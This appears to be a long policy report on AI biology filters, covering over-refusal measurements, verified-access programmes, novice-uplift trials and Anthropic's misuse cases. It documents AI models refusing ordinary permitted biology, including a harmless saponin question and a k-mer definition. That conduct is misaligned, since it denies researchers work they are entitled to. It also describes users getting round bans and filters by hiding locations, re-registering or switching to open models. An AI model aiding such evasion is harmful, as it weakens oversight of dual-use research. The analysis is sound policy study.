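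Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, so excessive refusal was mainly a problem with Anthropic's strictest models. It also affected Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 at launch, so a researcher whose prompt the classifier sent to Opus 4.8 could be refused again.

SecureBio deliberately included many borderline topics in the permitted tier to find out where models start refusing. Ten of the tier's 24 themes, with 60 of its 144 prompts, concern subjects such as virology, epidemiology, biosafety and the history of biological weapons. A random sample of biologists' questions would contain far fewer of these, so the scores, including Sonnet 4.6's refusal of a quarter of the tier, exaggerate how often a typical biologist would be refused.

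Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 of the permitted prompts in at least seven of ten runs. Of these, 23 were among the 60 borderline prompts, including five of the six on how pathogens evolve. The other ten were among the 84 prompts on plainly ordinary biology, including three of the six on protein engineering and two of the six on structural biology. SecureBio describes the model as too strict near the boundary, not across biology in general. That is mostly right, but about one in eight is still a high rate of refusal for ordinary questions.

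Strict models also did not reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. In the most dangerous tier, nearly every model answered prompts it should have refused on one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. Opus 4.8 answered ten of the 12 prompts on that theme and Sonnet 4.6 answered six. Yet Sonnet 4.6 refused most of the questions about pathogen evolution that SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask.

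### Hazardous answers from other models

A strict filter protects the public less if an attacker can get an answer from another model. To check this, SecureBio counted how many of the 398 hazardous prompts at least one model would answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379, and adding five more models raised the total to 388, or 97.5%. Every model in the panel consistently refused the other ten.

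The count shows that someone will get a reply, but not that the reply would work, because BioTIER does not score accuracy or completeness. Open-weight models also still trail the best closed ones. Anthropic's case for the filter rests on that gap, since it says Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities not available elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for the hardest problems in designing or producing a weapon, but it gives much less support for blocking a textbook question, which a free model can answer just as well.

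A model can refuse a larger share of hazardous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of hazardous prompts when SecureBio retested it in July, up from 45.5% in May, and it answered almost as many permitted prompts as before. Google seems to have added a new filter between the two tests. No model has yet achieved this at the 95% level where the strict Claude models operate, and gaining the last few percentage points may well cause the most refusals of honest users' harmless requests.

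### A week in the life of a filter

SecureBio did not include Fable 5 among the 52 models, but it later tested Opus 5.5, whose safeguards resemble those on Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the permitted prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts both times.

To score as low as it did in October, Opus 5.5 must have refused about 30 of the 84 ordinary prompts, even if it also refused all 60 borderline ones. By 5 November, its score was roughly what a model would get by refusing the borderline prompts and answering nearly all the ordinary ones. BioTIER gives no credit for an answer from a fallback model, so these scores may overstate how much people using Anthropic's own products lost.

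SecureBio traced the improvement to the filters around the model blocking less often. In its model card for Fable 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic said it had continued to reduce false positives since Fable 5.1. It is good news that a company can allow so many more harmless questions in a week without allowing more of the dangerous ones, but it also suggests that many of October's refusals added very little safety. A scientist who gave up on Opus 5.5 in October would have had no particular reason to try again in November.

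Filter updates can also disrupt research methods. If a laboratory uses an AI agent in its analysis, an update can change which steps the agent completes, even if the laboratory has changed nothing. SecureBio began its regular tracking because a company's model card describes the safeguards around the time of release and can be out of date a few weeks later.

### One question about soap

Bede Constantinides, a microbial genomics researcher, and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, give an example of this in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). In September they asked several models to research saponin, a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample. An enzyme can then destroy the human DNA and leave the microbes' DNA for sequencing. This research is defensive because its purpose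 is to detect infections.

Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models and the older Opus 5 answered. Quick graded the reports and gave the highest score, 85%, to those from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 got 75%. The DeepSeek report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, while the Opus 5 report cost $2.15. The pair used the models through an outside service, and the request was not passed to a weaker Claude model when Opus 5.5 refused, although Opus 5 could evidently handle it.

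This is one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare in general. But it shows that a researcher can be refused help on a harmless topic and get a good answer elsewhere within minutes. Constantinides also complained that the filters were erratic. In one week, an Opus model had refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a given length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

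### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent classifier would make some of these mistakes, because attackers are so rare. In an invented example, a company receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it raises 99 true alarms and about 500,000 false ones. The table shows what happens if the company cuts false alarms by 85% without missing more attacks.

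| | First filter | After an 85% cut |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 500,000 | about 75,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 760 |

Even the improved filter raises more than 750 false alarms for each true one. For the two to be equally common, it would have to flag only one harmless request in 100,000.

Defenders of the filters can reply that counting alarms is the wrong test, because a fallback does little harm, while a missed attack may do a great deal. Suppose each false alarm wastes $10 of somebody's time, which is also an invented figure. The first filter then costs honest users $5 million, or about $50,000 for each malicious request it catches. For an attack that could do $1 trillion of damage, the filter is worth having if diverting each malicious request to the weaker model lowers the chance of the attack by more than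 about 1 in 20 million, which a cautious person could easily believe.

This reply is strong and justifies a good deal of inconvenience for people who ask about their blood tests, but it has two weak points. First, if an attacker can get an equally good answer from an open-weight model, the filter doesn't lower the chance of an attack, so even a tiny cost is wasted. Second, the reply counts every false alarm as a flat $10 cost. Hardly anyone will notice the 75,000 remaining false alarms if they are spread evenly across the public, but if they fall on 750 virologists who make 100 requests each, those virologists have in effect lost the model and the research they could have done with it.

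### Who is hit hardest

Real false alarms are much closer to the second case. Virologists, toxicologists, and the chemists and biologists who design molecules for new drugs lose the most, because their ordinary subject is on the restricted list. They routinely encounter a fallback on the tasks where they most need a strong model. The filter affects cancer geneticists less and physicists hardly at all.

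The loss can be large. At the launch in June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein designers. In their study, nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. A university protein designer who took the same problem to Fable 5 would have got Opus 4.8 instead. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses from the two classes of model, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos about 80% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if these results are even roughly right, a drug designer loses more than the $10 fallback suggests.

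Researchers without specialist colleagues may lose even more. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, work for 16 hours on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Participants in its tests generally used a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small, and users may overrate a tool they have just relied on. Still, it suggests that a frontier model can partly stand in for an expert a laboratory lacks. A small hospital laboratory blocked by the filter is often without the specialist colleagues that researchers at a well-staffed institute could ask instead.

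Topic filters also tend to work against giving priority to need. Infectious diseases cause a larger share of illness in poor countries than in rich ones, and a classifier is much more likely to flag research on them than research on heart disease. Of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, 174 involve select agents, including the virus that causes Lassa fever. Nobody has published fallback rates by country or disease, so the size of this effect is unknown.

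Anthropic's answer for these researchers is a verification programme that lifts many of the biology filters for people it has vetted.

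## Verified access for biologists at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. It reportedly has two levels. Approval for standard use covers a whole team and needs renewal every year, while approval for high-risk use covers a single project and needs renewal every six months. In October Anthropic expanded a similar scheme for security professionals, with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

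OpenAI has offered biologists verified access for longer than Anthropic has, through several overlapping programmes, and its published terms describe in some detail how a scientist can join them.

### How OpenAI's programmes grew

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, and turned on stricter safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Through the program, scientists at selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block help with weapons. To apply, an institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and request the application from its account representative.

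OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. At first only qualified US customers with Enterprise contracts could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre. Applicants had to show that their research had a clear public benefit, that they had people and rules to prevent misuse, and that only approved staff had access to the model.

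In May the company added Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes its two parts. One offers sponsored access to vetted developers of defensive tools, such as early warning systems for outbreaks. The other extends direct access to "select U.S. government and allied partners" that work on public health and biodefence. The first developer OpenAI named was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The first institutions included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI, which was working on an Ebola outbreak at the time.

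Organisations outside the United States could apply from June. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* explains that the company also began to run a managed workspace for qualified applicants without an Enterprise account. The preview ended in September, and published prices took effect on 5 October. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which sponsors access for academic laboratories. The plan covers only US universities, so a university in Brazil or Kenya still has no equivalent. Large American companies had a route into the programme for six months before OpenAI made an offer designed for university laboratories.

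### What approval unlocks

With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI shifted much of the protection against misuse from the model to the process of deciding who can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as GPT-5.5, then the company's general flagship, with extra training on life sciences data. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available flagship models. The model should still refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon, but a filter should no longer interrupt a scientist who asks an advanced question about a virus.

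OpenAI continues to monitor use after the model has answered. It uses automated classifiers, account-level warning signs and sometimes human specialists to detect weapons work, unauthorised users and research outside the approved purpose. It can then ask for an explanation, narrow the access or end it. This spares honest users most interruptions, but someone who has deceived the vetters could get a dangerous answer before anybody notices.

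The extra training seems to have mattered less than the missing filters. OpenAI reported that, on its own tests, the June model scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics. The gap was wider on problems from real laboratory work, at 63.2% against 55.8%. But GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI had not trained specifically on virology, did worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Virologists approved in June therefore mainly gained a model that would answer their questions.

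Biologists without approval can still use OpenAI's general models. GPT-5.5 refused fewer biology questions than the strict Claude models in SecureBio's tests, so rejection by Anthropic's verification programme probably hinders the average biologist more than rejection by OpenAI's.

OpenAI has since split GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, Discovery and Research, as described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the older 5.5 model with additional safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval must pass a further review to get Research access.

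OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists four biology tests that the June card did not include. One concerns how coronaviruses enter cells, and another uses the gene therapy viruses on which Anthropic had tested its own models. These tests measure skills closer to what someone would need to redesign a virus, which may be why only a limited set of organisations can use the new model.

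OpenAI also has a programme for scientists who don't need a specialised model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biology under a separate contract. It lists many permitted purposes, from vaccine development to supervised teaching. But the contract doesn't specify which refusals or filters change after approval, so applicants have to accept its duties without knowing exactly what they will get in return.

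### The terms side by side

The table compares the main programmes. The terms for Rosalind Biodefense come from OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the application page for developers. The details of Anthropic's programme are less clear.

| | GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's biology access for mainline models | Rosalind Biodefense (developers) | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
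| Applicants and countries | Eligible organisations worldwide; US university laboratories through the Academic Plan | Organisations; no countries named | Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and smaller commercial teams worldwide | Teams for standard use, single projects for high-risk use; countries unclear |
| Evidence | Verified organisation, research purpose, governance and security | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls on insiders | Project plan, budget, plan for sharing results, biosecurity and security measures | Unclear |
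| Unlocked | Discovery or Research models, with fewer refusals in advanced biology | Mainline models for approved biology work; changes to filters not specified | GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's programming interface | Many of the biology filters on Claude |
| Still blocked | Help with weapons; use in products for outside customers | Any use outside the approved application | Help with weapons | Unclear |
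| Monitoring | Automated checks and some specialist review; stricter for Discovery | The customer oversees its own users and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours | Same model-level monitoring as GPT-Rosalind | Unclear |
| Renewal | No fixed term given | No fixed term given; OpenAI can ask for new documents at any time | No fixed term given | Yearly for standard use, every six months for high-risk use |
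| Price | Published rates; sponsored seats under the Academic Plan | No separate fee given | Free | Unclear |
| Appeal | Instructions in the decision notice, then OpenAI Support; no formal appeal described | None described | No detailed feedback; applicants may resubmit | Unclear |

OpenAI's criteria leave much to the company's judgement. The select agent rules list the convictions and citizenships that bar a scientist from working with anthrax. A criterion like "strong governance and safety oversight" is much less specific, and OpenAI alone decides whether an applicant meets it. During the preview, the form in OpenAI's *Request access* stated only that applicants the company could not admit yet might be eligible later.

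The contract for mainline models is also one-sided. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or for its business, and it can change the terms by posting a new version online. If someone misuses the access and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that the law prohibits from agreeing to this. A university's lawyers could take a long time to review that clause.

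### Three applicants

Three hypothetical applicants illustrate how the rules work. The first is a San Diego drug company with 200 staff that wants to develop a painkiller from snail venom. Its scientists could presumably share one standard approval at Anthropic, though Anthropic might class the venom project as high-risk and review it separately every six months.

To apply to OpenAI, an employee authorised to represent a company confirms the company's identity, describes the research and chooses how OpenAI should handle the company's data. If the company passes the review, an owner or administrator of its account accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation. An administrator then switches the model on for named scientists. OpenAI warns that approval, activation and each user's permissions are separate steps, so a scientist at an approved company may still not see the model. These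 steps are tedious but routine for a business with lawyers and an IT department.

Small drug developers often pay outside laboratories to run their experiments. OpenAI's approval covers "internal work by authorized personnel", and the company's help page doesn't specify whether a contractor's scientists can qualify. If they can't, the people who do the experiments may be unable to use the model used to plan them.

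The second applicant is a public-health laboratory in Liberia that has 12 staff and sequences virus samples from patients with suspected Ebola. It can't use the Academic Plan because it isn't at a US university. The route for governments covers the United States and "allied partners", but OpenAI doesn't define "allied". The laboratory could apply as an ordinary organisation and pay the published rates. Rosalind Biodefense is a much better fit because it is free, accepts applicants from any country and lists early detection of outbreaks among its aims.

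To apply, the laboratory must explain its project, budget, biosecurity measures and computer security in more than ten text boxes of up to 2,500 characters each. OpenAI also asks what the laboratory could achieve with different levels of funding. The company reviews proposals as they arrive but gives no deadline for a decision, and it describes no faster route for a laboratory in the middle of an outbreak. If it rejects the proposal, it won't explain in detail why, so the director could revise it and reapply but would have to guess what was wrong.

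If the application succeeds, somebody still has to connect the model to the laboratory's own software, because the free access comes through a programming interface. OpenAI also doesn't specify what counts as adequate biosafety oversight in a country with few inspectors. CEPI has been approved, but an approved organisation can't share its access with outsiders. CEPI could use GPT-Rosalind to analyse the laboratory's samples and send back the results, but the Liberian scientists would then depend on CEPI to ask the questions.

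The third applicant is a retired virologist in Leeds who writes free software for detecting viruses in sewage. She may know more virology than anyone at the drug company, and her research is plainly defensive, but she has no employer. Both GPT-Rosalind and the mainline programme require an organisation. Rosalind Biodefense accepts "other qualified research teams", which might include her if she found collaborators. Anthropic's standard level also covers a team, and it is unclear whether someone working alone would qualify.

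She could register a company. OpenAI's mainline contract would then require her to have a reporting channel for misconduct, divide sensitive duties between people and name someone to watch for insider threats. The published terms don't explicitly exclude one-person companies, but it is hard to see how she could honestly sign when she would be the applicant, the only user and the person responsible for reporting her own misconduct.

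OpenAI's rules exclude the virologist from verified access, although no one has judged her dangerous. She can still use OpenAI's general models, with free add-ons that connect them to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. If those models refuse a question, she can try an open-weight model, as Constantinides and Quick did with their question about saponin.

### Why the companies vet institutions

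The companies have good reason to prefer institutions. Unlike an AI company, an institution knows who its staff are, sees what they do in the laboratory and can dismiss them. When OpenAI notices a suspicious request from an approved university, it can ask the university to investigate, and the university has its own access and reputation to protect. If the request comes from an anonymous subscriber, the company can do little except close the account, and the subscriber can open another under a new name.

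Vetting also provides information that a classifier can't get from the text of a question. A user's employer, funded project and inspected laboratory are evidence of their purpose, even if they don't prove it.

Without verified access, a company would have to loosen the filters for everyone or leave all virologists with the weaker model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* presents verified access as a way to develop countermeasures faster and respond better to crises. Scientists who pass verification are much better off than they would be with the filters alone. The main difficulties are deciding who should pass and knowing how much verification can prove about them.

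### Strong institutions and paying customers

The checks favour well-resourced institutions. A large drug company has a compliance office, security staff and written procedures, so it can copy much of the application from existing documents. A laboratory of 12 people has to take someone away from research to write one. Good paperwork has some connection to safety, because an organisation that can't say who uses its computers can't control who uses the model. But it also reflects wealth, and OpenAI's published criteria don't account for that.

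Access to one model can also help a laboratory get access to the next. If GPT-Rosalind speeds up research, the admitted laboratories will publish more and win more grants, which will make their next applications to OpenAI look even more credible. The size of this effect depends on how useful the model is, and there is little independent evidence about that so far. In one early test, GPT-Rosalind predicted the behaviour of unpublished RNA sequences better than 95% of human experts, but OpenAI counted the best of ten attempts. The partners quoted in the announcements mostly describe their hopes for the model. Fourth Eon was "excited to test" it, and Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, welcomed the chance to explore what it could do.

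OpenAI's help page and application forms give no approval rates or waiting times. Approval rates by country and type of institution would show whether small laboratories are rejected more often. They would also help applicants decide whether to apply. A laboratory director in Liberia might commit two weeks of a scientist's time for a one-in-two chance of approval, but not for a one-in-50 chance.

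Another objection is that the safety rule also serves as a sales channel. OpenAI's first programme required a service agreement, and GPT-Rosalind began as a product for Enterprise customers. The launch announcement directed interested organisations to OpenAI's life sciences team and named the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners who would help customers use the model. An institution has to accept the prices as well as the safety terms before it can start.

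OpenAI's original restriction to Enterprise customers was probably stricter than safety required, at least for part of what GPT-Rosalind offers. OpenAI runs the Academic Plan on a Business workspace without automatically applying the privacy and security arrangements of Enterprise contracts, and evidently considers this safe enough. It could still say, correctly, that business accounts have the controls that accountability needs, such as a way to give named users access to the model and remove it when they leave. The free programmes also show that money isn't the only test.

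The commercial interest could also make vetting too lenient. OpenAI could lose a valuable contract if it rejected or later suspended a large drug company, a risk it doesn't face with a retired virologist. An outside reviewer with no share in the revenue would have less reason to favor the biggest customers, but OpenAI's published terms don't provide for one.

The companies also learn about other people's research plans through vetting. A customer in the mainline programme may use the models only for the purposes in its approved application and must tell OpenAI about any material change to what it submitted. If a team approved for diagnostics finds a weakness in a virus and wants to develop a drug instead, it may have to inform OpenAI, and perhaps wait for an answer, before it can use the models to follow up the discovery. Normally, the team would ask only its funder and university about such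 a change.

Having to describe research to an AI company is more awkward when the company does biology itself. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the new laboratory in September, the month Anthropic's verification programme began. Anthropic may keep the laboratory and the programme strictly separate, but a scientist who describes an unpublished project in an application could be describing it to a competitor that also decides whether the project gets the best available tool.

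### Credentials and intent

A credential check shows who someone is and where they work, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend to do. Anthropic's September report, which disclosed the two gain-of-function cases, described five cases in all. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes them as cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much legitimate virology also fits that description, so fitting it does not prove bad intent. But because these users were scientists, at least some of them might have passed an identity check. Gounder, a physician, adds that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

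Vetting institutions works least well when the institution itself is the threat. A state weapons programme can employ qualified scientists, run a well-equipped laboratory and write an excellent biosafety policy. OpenAI checks that businesses are genuine and screens them for compliance problems, which should catch a crude front company. A respected institute that secretly does military work would be much harder to detect, and its application might look better than the Liberian laboratory's.

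Vetting is better at keeping out people with little training and no institution behind them than at stopping trained insiders. Keeping out the untrained is useful because they stand to gain the most from a model that explains each step. Trained insiders gain less from basic explanations, but they already have the skills and perhaps the microbes, and approval removes filters that might have stopped them.

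The companies therefore have to keep checking after they approve someone. Anthropic's six-month renewals let it review high-risk projects again, although a dishonest researcher can lie on a renewal form as easily as on a first application. OpenAI looks for activity that doesn't match the approved purpose. This should expose a cancer researcher who asks how to spread a virus through the air, but it is much less likely to expose a vaccine researcher with the same plan, because that researcher's approved work already includes growing the virus, changing it and studying how it spreads.

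## How much misuse the restrictions prevent

Filters and vetting prevent harm only if a frontier model would otherwise have helped someone cause it. In February 2026 two research teams published experiments on how much AI models help beginners with biology. One team ran its experiment in a laboratory and found little benefit, while the other set problems on a computer and found a large benefit.

### Beginners in a laboratory and on a computer

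Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in summer 2025. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the most help that such filters could have blocked for these users.

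The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, and five without. AI users finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. They also succeeded at that task more often, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% of AI users succeeding compared with 63% of those without AI. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

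Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit both a small hindrance and a doubling. The trial was too small to narrow this range because far fewer people completed the tasks than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

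Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one coding or design task each, either with AI or without. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is always larger than the ratio of accuracies when accuracy rises.)

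| Test | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Hong: all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Zhang: all computer tasks, adjusted | over 17% | about 5% |
| Zhang: virology troubleshooting questions | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang: questions on human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Zhang: long virology task, key paper supplied | 53.4% | 58.2% |

On the virology questions, novices with AI beat experts without it, who scored 22.2% with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But the models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the scores partly reflect how willing people were to copy a good answer. Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This measure is loose, but it suggests that mid-2025 safeguards would have prevented very little of this kind of help.

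Practical skill helps reconcile the two results. A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test, but someone growing cells has to keep them alive and sterile for days and judge by eye whether they look healthy. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But practical skill can't be the whole explanation, because AI helped most with growing cells. It helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials and beginners couldn't spot the mistakes. One such mistake can ruin a whole series of laboratory tasks, but on a written test it makes only one answer wrong.

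The long virology task suggests another explanation. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on, and AI gave no advantage. They suspect that much of the models' usual value comes from finding the right information. If so, a filter matters least for dangerous knowledge that anyone can find in one well-known paper.

Even a participant who completed every task in Hong's trial would have been far from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to a working virus.

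### Skilled users and newer models

Neither team tested trained biologists or models from late 2026, so the trials probably understate the present danger. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Models have also improved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 alone scored 56% on the virology questions where Zhang's assisted novices scored 27.7%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

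The most direct evidence about skilled people comes from Anthropic's own exercises. In an earlier round of its crop-protection exercise, three pairs included a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist instead. Two of the three generalist pairs, working with Mythos 5, produced better plans than every specialist pair. Graders estimated that a team without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to do what these pairs did in 16 hours. In another exercise, five teams of three tried to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but less with obtaining and producing the agent, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Both exercises produced only written plans, so they can't show whether the model would help as much in a laboratory, where Hong's participants struggled.

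Anthropic uses such evidence to judge each model against two thresholds, one for known weapons and one for new ones. In July, it placed Opus 5 between the two, where it also places Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how the upper threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers develop new weapons, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, so they might well have crossed the old threshold. The tests behind the judgement are also small. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision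 on Mythos 5.1 from outside the company, noted that they may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

Many specialists are still worried. Bettelheim and Owens report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this for unskilled individuals and estimated a modest effect for mid-2025 models. The survey is evidence of informed concern about where the technology is heading, but it didn't measure uplift.

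A lapse at Anthropic gives some indication of how often people seek dangerous help when there are no filters to block it. For 11 months, until April 2026, the company's biology filters did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested its models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had weak screening. After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search all 133 million exchanges. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing, and a sample of the test transcripts. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

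This suggests that serious attackers are rare, but 50,000 people is a small sample for measuring how rare. Even if the search missed nobody, the true rate could be as high as about one in 17,000 at 95% confidence, which would be 600 people among ten million users. The contractors were also at work, and most of their conversations were short.

### Five cases and 35 research efforts

More is known about a few users whom Anthropic did consider worrying. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives details of the research in all five biology cases.

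| Research | Possible benefit | Possible danger | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus; the work was planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | A pandemic strain, through an accident or on purpose | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
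| Immune-evasion genes in the virus family that includes smallpox | Weakened viruses | Knowledge that could also strengthen a virus | Did not block the work |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Treatments | More harmful toxins | Mostly let the work through |

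The filter blocked requests in one case and limited Claude's help in another. In the other three, Anthropic relied on banning accounts. It says it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases because they were in countries it doesn't serve. It also says the filter let those two cases through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons capable of catastrophe.

Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and says it does "not assert that they intended harm". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. No outsider has enough detail to check whether the military institute had a weapons purpose, or whether the scientists would have known if it did. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat,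 which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. This precedent is a good reason for caution, but it also makes suspicion almost impossible to disprove, because an innocent scientist would look the same as an unwitting participant in a weapons programme.

The scientists had also hidden their locations. This is weak evidence of bad intentions, because anyone in a country Anthropic doesn't serve has to do the same to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. The scientist in the toxin case also asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. That is somewhat stronger evidence, although researchers also conceal unpublished targets from rivals.

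The same facts fit both a company preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities and one halting research that may well have been lawful where it took place. Which description fits better depends on the project. Intent matters less for the chikungunya and bird flu projects, because a more contagious virus could escape from a laboratory whose staff meant no harm. The US government stopped funding such work because of that danger. Venoms and toxins don't spread from person to person, so an accident with them could not start an epidemic. The argument for stopping those projects therefore depends almost entirely on what someone meant to do with the results, which Anthropic doesn't know.

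The report also shows that a ban can achieve little. Users connected with the chikungunya work regained access within days, the research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. Other companies' more permissive models accepted requests that Claude would have refused. The filter probably prevented more in the bird flu case. Anthropic estimates that its weaker models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning, much less than a newer model could have given.

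Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and only some had notable dual-use potential. The company doesn't say how many caused concern. If five did, for example, a ban on everyone at those institutions would also stop about 30 ordinary projects.

Letting people use a model can help prevent misuse. Anthropic learned of these projects because the scientists used Claude, and it shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. It says AI companies now see things about dual-use research that governments can't. When a scientist who has been refused switches to a model on the laboratory's own computer, AI companies can no longer see the work or warn others about it.

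### When an attacker can use another model

Restricting a model lowers total risk only to the extent that the model would help an attacker more than the best alternative they can still use. That depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the restricted one.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in mid-2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that this probably understates the gap. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if there was even a 5% chance that it was ahead, and companies keep some of their strongest models internal. The estimate is based on a general index of ability, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

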